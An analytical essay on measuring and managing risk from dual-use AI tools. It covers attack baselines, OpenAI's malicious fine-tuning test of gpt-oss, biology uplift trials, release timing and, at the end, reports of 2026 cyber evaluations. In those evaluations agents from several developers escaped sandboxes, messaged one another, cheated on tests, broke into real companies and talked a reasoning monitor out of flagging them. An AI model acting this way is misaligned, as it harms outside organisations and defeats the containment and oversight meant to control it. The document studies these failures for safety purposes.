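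The software also has to work correctly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models, found serious bugs in existing test programs. Many attack programs work directly with a language model's tokens instead of typed text. Some checked the pieces of an input separately and so accepted sequences that no user could produce by typing. In 3,000 test runs, a corrected check rejected only 2% more sequences than the old ones did, but the change affected 94% of the runs. This and similar corrections raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same models, test cases and attack method. The paper does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, a bug's effect could easily be larger than the difference a team is trying to measure.

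Scoring programs can have faults too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

When a team compares two attacks, it must give them equal computing budgets. Suppose one attack gets a single try at each case and works 20% of the time. An equally good attack that gets ten independent tries will work 89% of the time. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries, the time taken and the amount of computation, and separates the resources needed to find an attack from those needed to repeat it. Equal budgets are less suitable for testing a defence, since real attackers do not have to keep to them. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it within a day.

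Every method needs tuning, including older ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that the default settings of even the best published attacks suit the defences of their time. A team tends to spend much longer improving its own attack than running someone else's. It can correct for this by giving each method the same number of trial settings and the same staff time, and recording both.

Finally, the team should tune the attack on one set of cases and report results on a separate, held-out set. Otherwise it may choose a setting that was only lucky. Suppose that 20 settings of an attack each have a true success rate of 70%, and that their results are independent. On 40 cases, each would average 28 successes, but the luckiest of the 20 would typically score about 33. Testing on held-out cases removes most of this advantage, because the lucky setting has to succeed again on new cases.

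### An invented comparison on 40 cases

In this invented example, a team tests a new attack on a defence and compares it with an old attack, first with default settings and then after tuning.

| Attack | Successes in 40 cases | Success rate | Lead of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 32 | 80% | |
| Old attack, default settings | 12 | 30% | 50 points |
| Old attack, tuned | 28 | 70% | 10 points |

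Tuning the old attack removes 40 of the 50 points. The team then has to decide whether the last 10 could be due to chance. The new attack and the tuned one together succeeded in 60 of 80 attempts, or 75%. If both were really that good, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. The lead is therefore only 1.03 standard errors, and two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%. The same calculation for the untuned attack gives a lead of 4.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The 50-point lead is thus statistically solid, but most of it measures the team's neglect of the old attack.

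The formula assumes that each attack was tested on a separate set of 40 cases. If both were tested on the same 40, only the cases where one succeeded and the other failed can show which is better. The evidence for the new attack would be strongest if it succeeded on every case the old one did and on 4 more. Even then, if the attacks were equally good, all 4 disagreements would favour the same one with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so the result is inconclusive however the cases overlap.

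The new attack could still add something, since the 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 points worse to 29 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, the team would need about 290 separate cases for each attack, roughly seven times as many.

### Two errors from the same weak test

A team that tests the baseline only at its default settings will report a 50-point advance, which exaggerates what its new tool adds. Its estimate of V will then be far too high, and it may build or release a dangerous program for little gain.

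The same numbers can also make a defence look safe. If its maker tests only the untuned attack, it will report that the defence stops 28 of 40 attempts, or 70%, even though an old attack succeeds 70% of the time once tuned. Companies may then rely on the defence or release a model because of it. People who measure a tool's danger make the same error when their tests fail to bring out what the tool can do.

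Attack researchers and the makers of the defence both get more impressive results from a weak baseline, so neither has much reason to correct the test. This is a good argument for having somebody else run the test.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, partly on this kind of test. Outsiders can retrain open-weight models, so OpenAI would have learned little about the worst possible misuse by testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore used malicious fine-tuning to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

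They worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the company's threshold and they did not expect more training to change that.

The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the internal system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They trained it first to stop refusing requests, then to do better at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

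It compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what someone could get by tricking a closed model. In cybersecurity the only comparison was with the ordinary o3, which refused just 0.7% of the time.

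| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests at OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, like every other model in the test |

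Training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity, partly because the original model refused many of the questions on one biology test. The fine-tuned model beat human experts at long written answers about biological threats but was still worse than them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Other training and sampling methods added at most four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-equipped attacker could make that many attempts offline, for example while searching open-source code for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

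Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially improve on the best of them. In cybersecurity, all the models they tested were well below the "High" capability threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The test informed only the release decision, since OpenAI had almost finished the model by then.

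The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which broke the rule about tuning every method. This error made the test more cautious, because the same training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made gpt-oss appear to add even less.

Failing to bring out everything gpt-oss could do would be more serious, because the model would then look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons this might have happened. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Some results had margins of error several points wide, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

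OpenAI can monitor o3 and close an abuser's account, but it can do neither with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. A score below o3's suggests that the model's abilities are limited, but it does not show that attackers already have the same abilities without supervision. The scores of other open-weight models are better evidence of that, at least for August 2025.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. Under OpenAI's narrow terms for the review, METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That probably ruled out any large new collection of expert data. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI lists which recommendations it did and did not adopt in the model's documentation, so readers can see where the test fell short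 of the reviewers' advice.

### What Concordia AI and Z.AI ask for

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, recommend this kind of test to every developer of advanced open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the gpt-oss study as an example. They ask developers to simulate tampering before release and to consider every way an outsider could change the weights, not only further training. Auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Developers should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models, and repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training methods, the design, the model's tools or the form of release.

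The framework divides possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with money and expertise comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. The simulated attacker therefore has to be as capable as the strongest group, even if the developer mainly fears amateurs.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only simplified ones. The developer then puts the release in one of three zones:

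| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from modified versions | Publishes the full weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Releases in stages or restricts access |
| Red | The model crosses a stated danger line | Suspends or postpones the release |

Z.AI released its own model, GLM-5.3, in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers. The company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

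The framework is more complete than the gpt-oss test, especially in its rules about repeating tests. But it sets no minimum budget for the simulated attacks, so one developer could spend a week on tampering and another six months, and both could say they had followed it. Lighter testing for weaker models also becomes less safe as closed models improve, since a model could be well below the best ones and still be dangerous. The framework partly addresses this through periodic reviews, in which developers check whether small increases have together changed what is safe to release.

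### Staff and computing costs

Studies that run strong baselines rarely report the cost, so any estimate has to rely on scattered figures. Nasr and colleagues describe a standard run of one widely used automated attack as 500 rounds of 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries to produce one short input, or about 10 million for 40 cases. Trying ten settings on a separate set of 40 cases would add about 100 million. A university group can run this many queries on a small model on its own computers, but sending them to a large commercial model could be very expensive.

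People often do better than these programs, but they also cost money. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers call large-scale human testing expensive but don't give a total. In the gpt-oss study, 12 biologists with doctorates answered 52 questions to provide a human comparison for one test, after other experts had written the questions.

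Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but they do not report what OpenAI itself spent. Few universities could repeat the study, because a tester imitating such an attacker would still need computing on a similar scale and a working system for training large models. Wallace and his four co-authors also had a lot of help. They thank about 30 colleagues by name, several of them for work on training or on designing or running tests.

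The 4 researcher-months in the earlier invented budget seem plausible for a narrower project, such as testing one defence on a small open model, though no published accounts confirm them. The work includes reading the defence closely, correcting and adapting several attacks, tuning them and checking the results by hand. Shared software can shorten this work, but somebody still has to understand the new defence. *AdversariaLLM* provides 12 attack methods and 13 scoring programs in a common format, and the partly automated search from 2021 can be a starting point for image classifiers.

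A team can also save money by deciding beforehand how large an improvement would matter. Detecting a 10-point lead takes about 290 cases per attack, but 40 are enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point lead over an old attack that succeeds half the time. If only a large improvement would justify the danger of a new tool, the smaller test is enough, though the team can't then draw conclusions about smaller differences.

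### Baselines as dual-use tools

A baseline that reliably defeats current defences is also useful to attackers. In the invented comparison, an attacker who had only the untuned version would gain 40 points from the team's tuned baseline and at most about 10 more from the new tool. A team that withholds the new tool but publishes the tuned baseline may therefore still give attackers most of the improvement.

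Researchers who study image classifiers usually publish everything. Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. released the code for all their attacks so that others could check the results and test new defences properly. This was reasonable for research models that nobody relied on for protection. Releasing code is harder to justify for attacks on language models that read people's email or control software. Wallace et al. described their training only in general terms and withheld the fine-tuned weights, because they did not want to show attackers how to repeat the work.

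Sharing baselines between laboratories lowers each one's costs but puts the strongest attacks in one place, where a single leak would expose them all. The collection can also help people or programs invent new attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents did much better at this kind of work when they had a library of earlier methods.

A build gate that requires a baseline thus requires a team to make one dual-use tool before it makes another. Because the baseline consists of known methods, it doesn't need a further baseline of its own. Before tuning starts, the team should test the baseline's containment, list who has access to it, and decide whether to release it, separately from the decision about releasing its results. The earlier advice was to keep baseline attacks and scoring programs in a repository apart from the new tool, and the tuned attacks should go in a third, private repository.

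A laboratory could also act as the trusted operator described earlier, keeping its tuned attacks and running them on other teams' defences when asked. It would need staff to run the tests and decide whose requests to accept, and outsiders would find it harder to check that it had tuned the attacks properly.

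## Whether a new tool adds to what attackers already have

How much a tool would help the people likely to misuse it depends on their skills and on what they can already get, and even a strong adversarial baseline does not measure this. Supporters of building first and supporters of preconditions disagree about it more often than about any other fact. If attackers would gain almost nothing, a leak does little damage and the team can decide about release later, but if they would gain a lot, the team needs its security in place before it writes any code.

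### With the tool and without it

To measure marginal uplift, researchers give two similar groups the same task and let only one use the tool. The uplift is the difference between their results, and its meaning depends on what the comparison group may use. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, advise asking how far a model adds to the risk from older technology such as internet search engines. That was a natural comparison when language models were new. Now that anyone can download several good models, a team that wants to release another should give the comparison group both the internet and the best public alternative.

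Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 14% with the best open model and 15% with the new tool. The new tool adds 5 percentage points over the internet alone but only 1 over the open model. A team deciding about its own tool needs the comparison with the open model, the kind OpenAI tried to make for gpt-oss. A government deciding whether AI has made the task too easy needs the comparison with the internet alone.

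Tests that compare a model's score with a person's are cheaper. Liu and colleagues consider precisely specified human baselines critical for judging what new models add. But a high score shows only what the model can do by itself, and someone who cannot ask the right questions or recognise a wrong answer may gain much less from the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus participants tried to make carried only the gene for a fluorescent protein. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

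The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using such models. Nobody received a protocol, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

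| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the core sequence. The models seem to have helped people grow cells, although the difference was statistically significant only among those who attended regularly. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

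Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one fixed in advance.

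The same statistical model put the ratio for the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval runs from about 4.5% to 15.5%. Cubing 1.42 to get the uplift for a sequence of three tasks would overstate it, because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others.

The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core sequence. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

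The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is just inside the estimated range for the core sequence, but the predicted gain of 15 percentage points is too large, because even the top of that range would add only about 9 points to the internet group's actual rate. People can therefore draw different conclusions from the trial depending on whether they look at ratios or absolute gains, and the absolute gain is what matters for expected harm.

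### What the trial leaves open

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of the trial's researchers. Participants struggled with molecular cloning (assembling DNA), partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly do some design work by themselves, where earlier models could only explain it. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

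Automation could matter even without better models. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high, a model from the same period, write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A person loaded each program and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts worked. The task was easier than the cloning task in the trial because it used a commercial kit and the manufacturer's instructions, but the robot did work that novices often get wrong by hand.

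Other features of the trial may have made success more likely than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so participants didn't have to find equipment or buy supplies without attracting attention. The researchers also divided the process into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one task's product through to the end. However, a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

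The trial also tested only novices. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. Whether it matters more depends on how many people of each kind would try. In an invented example, 1,000 novices attempt something harmful, and a tool raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.14%, which adds 0.4 expected successes. If the tool also raises the chance for each of 20 experts from 10% to 15%, it adds one more expected success. The experts account for most of the extra harm, even though there are 50 times as many novices and the tool multiplies both groups' chances by about the same factor.

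Trials with experts are much harder to run because, as METR points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. But a team that makes a specialised design tool especially needs a trial with experts, since novices may not be able to use the tool at all.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on computers. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without language models on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison.

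The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using models 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%. Part of what held the novices back was evidently their limited ability to use the models. Agents that need less direction could reduce that barrier even without better knowledge of biology.

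The ratio of 4.16 concerns correct answers and the ratio of 1.42 concerns working cells, DNA and viruses, so averaging them would be meaningless. The laboratory figure is the better guide for a tool that helps make a physical weapon, because somebody still has to do the physical work. An attack on a computer system has no such stage, so a team building a flaw finder should not be much reassured by the laboratory trial. It shouldn't use the figure of 4.16 either, since Zhang did not test hacking.

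### What the surveys of biological tools count

Supporters of open release also argue that attackers can already download so many powerful tools that one more would make little difference. Three statistics often appear in this debate: 23% of the leading biological AI tools have high misuse potential, 61.5% of those are fully open source, and only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) repeats all three from the International AI Safety Report. They appear to come from two surveys of different sets of tools.

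RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, produced the figures on misuse potential and openness. Zakaria's slides on the survey, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), describe how the researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57. They gave each of these a composite score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should get case-by-case review. The 13 red tools are 23% of the 57, and 61.5% of the 13 is eight tools.

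The 23% applies only to the 57 tools that the researchers selected as state of the art, not to all 1,131. RAND also says that its framework includes a tool's accessibility, along with its capabilities, potential for misuse and maturity. An open tool may score higher partly because it is open, which would raise the share of open tools among those rated red.

The figure on safeguards probably comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 360 biological models, chosen mainly for being recent and important. Fewer than 3% had safeguards such as access controls or filtered training data.

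Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a later, much larger survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers found about 34,000 papers in academic databases, then used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details. They reviewed 72 notable models by hand.

| Finding | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Documented safeguards of any kind | 3.2% |
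| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Published weights | 23% |
| Published code for running the model | 58% |
| Access only through the developer's programming interface | 3.8% |

General-purpose frontier language models account for over half of the models with safeguards. Of the other models surveyed, which are specialised for biology, only 1.4% have safeguards. Epoch AI checked every reported safeguard by hand, which removed false reports but would not have found safeguards that the software missed or that developers never documented. It did not assess whether the safeguards work.

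The two surveys show that developers of biological tools seldom restrict them. But a tool without safeguards may be harmless, and neither survey measures how much any of the tools would add to an attacker's abilities. Pannu and colleagues wrote that the small studies done by then had not measured this for models trained on biological data. A team can use the surveys to find tools to compare with its own. If its new tool does no better than the best open one at the same tasks, p₀ is high and withholding the tool achieves little. If the new tool can do something that none of the open ones can, the number of tools without safeguards is irrelevant.

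The comparison also needs repeating because the alternatives keep changing. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the survey. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing an observatory to update them.

### Before and after exploit code comes out

In computer security, researchers can also measure uplift by counting attacks on a flaw before and after someone publishes working exploit code. None of the studies cited here makes that comparison, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. A useful comparison would need more than a simple count, which could mislead either side of the debate over releasing code.

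A rise in attacks after exploit code is published does not show that the code caused it. Code often appears around the same time as a patch and a public description of the flaw, and attackers can learn from both. Researchers also tend to write code for the most serious flaws, which attackers would probably have chosen anyway. Published code also helps defenders recognise attacks, so some of the increase may be attacks they would previously have missed.

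A better study would match flaws that have published code with similar flaws that became public at the same time without it. Suppose weekly attacks rose from 10 to 100 in the group with code and from 10 to 60 in the group without. Researchers would then attribute 40 extra attacks a week to the code, rather than the 90 they would get by counting only the first group.

The study would also have to count successful break-ins, because defenders may install patches faster once code is public. Suppose the group with public code has 100 attacks and 30% of the attacked systems are still vulnerable, while the other group has 60 attacks and 60% are still vulnerable. The first group would have 30 break-ins and the second 36, so publication would have helped defenders overall despite attracting more attacks. If publication had not sped up patching, the 100 attacks would have produced 60 break-ins, and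 publication would have done serious harm.

So the result depends heavily on how defenders respond. Publishing code is easiest to justify when a fix exists but administrators tend to delay installing it until they see proof of danger. The justification is weakest for equipment that nobody can update, because its owners can do little with the warning.

### How much time withholding buys

Even if a tool adds a lot, withholding it protects people only until attackers get an equivalent. If u is the extra misuse that release would cause each month and T is the number of months until an equivalent appears, then

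harm averted ≈ u × T

The gap between open and closed AI models gives a rough idea of T. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about 4 months behind closed ones overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months for two leading Chinese models. If releasing a tool would cause 5 units of misuse a month, withholding it would avert about 20 units over 4 months or 35 over 7.

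This assumes that nothing else changes during the delay. If defenders need D months to prepare, and release would cause no extra misuse after that, the harm averted is u multiplied by the smaller of T and D. The table again uses u = 5 and assumes that defenders start preparing immediately, whether or not the team releases the tool.

| Months defenders need | Misuse if released now | Averted by a 4-month delay | Averted by a 7-month delay |
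|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| 24 | 120 | 20 | 35 |

When defenders need only 3 months, even the shorter delay prevents all the misuse, and the team can release the tool after those 3 months. When they need 24 months, a 4-month delay prevents only a sixth of the misuse. That is still more in absolute terms than it prevents in the first row, but the team should not treat the problem as solved. If defenders would start work only after seeing the tool, the delay could achieve nothing unless the team shares the tool with them.

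Withholding a tool also deprives defenders of it. If withholding prevents u units of harm each month but loses defenders b units of benefit, the net gain over a delay of T months is roughly (u − b) × T, as long as the equivalent tool helps both sides in the same way when it arrives. With u at 5 and b at 3, a 4-month delay gains 8 units. If b is 6, the same delay loses 4 units, and a longer one loses more. The length of the delay alone therefore doesn't determine whether withholding is worthwhile. Giving selected defenders early access, as in a staged release, reduces b and can turn a loss into a gain.

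A delay of a few months can be very valuable when the possible harm is catastrophic. If releasing a tool would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same number as in the hypothetical virus laboratory example earlier, a 4-month delay would avert about 333. The delay has no value if attackers already have an equivalent tool, and little value if the tool only makes minor online fraud slightly easier, especially if many defenders are waiting for it.

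The measured gaps are for general AI models, and a particular tool could take much more or less time to match. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological models depends more on data than on computing power, so a team whose tool relies on unusual private data may keep its lead longer than one that paid for more computing power. But *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly reproduce parts of restricted tools from scientific papers, documentation, public datasets and open-source software. T could then be very short for a team that withholds its code but publishes a detailed description of its method.

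T also has to reflect the attackers a team fears most. A government with its own AI researchers may build an equivalent tool before anyone publishes one, while an amateur may need several months after a tool is published to learn how to use it. A leak can end the delay at any time.

These short gaps are a problem for anyone who plans to build a tool, withhold it while measuring its uplift, and then decide whether to release it. The laboratory trial with novices ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. An open model could match a new closed one before a similar trial had started.

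METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. It says this works only if a release is at least partly reversible, as when a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. Nobody can do that with published weights or code, so a team that wants to publish them has to measure uplift first. Because it has only a few months to do this, it needs the tasks, participants and comparison group ready before it finishes the tool.

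## Whether developers keep to their preconditions

A precondition protects nobody if a team skips it or wrongly believes it is in place. In 2026, AI models from four large developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be limited to practice targets.

All four companies were running cyber evaluations, in which a model receives a practice target and tries to break in. Developers usually run these tests without the filters and monitoring they apply to customers, because they want to measure everything the model can do. Outsiders' protection then depends almost entirely on containment.

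### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet or contact one another, and it had tested the sandboxes meant to ensure this, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to reach the internet, and left messages for one another on it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on their test.

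Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's sandbox test had evidently been much weaker than an attack by these agents, so it had the same flaw as a badly tuned adversarial baseline.

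OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the shared service in this way, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' heavy use caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents got back onto the internet by another route. OpenAI did not link the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

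Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A written rule that any contact between supposedly isolated agents ends the run could have helped, because the staff on call would not have had to decide whether to stop. A restart rule would have helped too, because OpenAI repaired one flaw without establishing that the agents could not find another.

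Two more preconditions were not met. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the comparison makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident.

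METR explains that some of the tasks were also impossible by mistake. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that keeps trying to complete an impossible task is likely to look for a way around it, so checking that each task has a solution is a containment measure as well as good test design.

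OpenAI has since removed the shared service from these sandboxes. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where they use tools. It is also adding two independent layers of network isolation for risky work and writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

METR's account of what the agents did is independent, within limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is complete.

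The weakness may also be harder to avoid outside a laboratory. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that email, chat and shared documents could connect people's personal AI agents in the same way that the package service connected OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could remove the package service, but nobody can remove email, chat and shared documents from an office.

### Anthropic's open connection

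Anthropic started checking its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests built with Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

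In the most damaging case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of that company's data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

These models did not have to defeat a sandbox, so the simple containment test suggested earlier for small groups would have exposed the mistake. In that test, a harmless program tries to contact an outside machine. OpenAI's sandboxes might well have passed it, since they blocked direct access and the agents got out through a supporting service. A team therefore needs to run the simple test for setup mistakes and also have a capable attacker look for flaws in the containment.

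Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for either. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Its July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 55,000 runs (39%), and reviewers would still have had to recognise the problem.

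In August Anthropic found transcripts that the July review had missed, including one that recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins as serious. The assumption of isolation had therefore been false in at least one test about six months before anyone checked it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task.

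The strongest evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through its transcript and edited what it saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most replays. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

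Some of the models continue to attack despite strong signs that a target is real, so a team has to build containment that does not depend on the model stopping on its own. Correct instructions and a closed connection might be enough if the models had attacked real systems only because someone misinformed them.

Monitoring has the same weakness if it relies on the model's own account. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts, its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's arguments led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

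### One contractor and several developers

Meta had a similar failure when its Muse Spark 1.1 model entered another company's systems and changed them, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta said it was investigating. According to Willison, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

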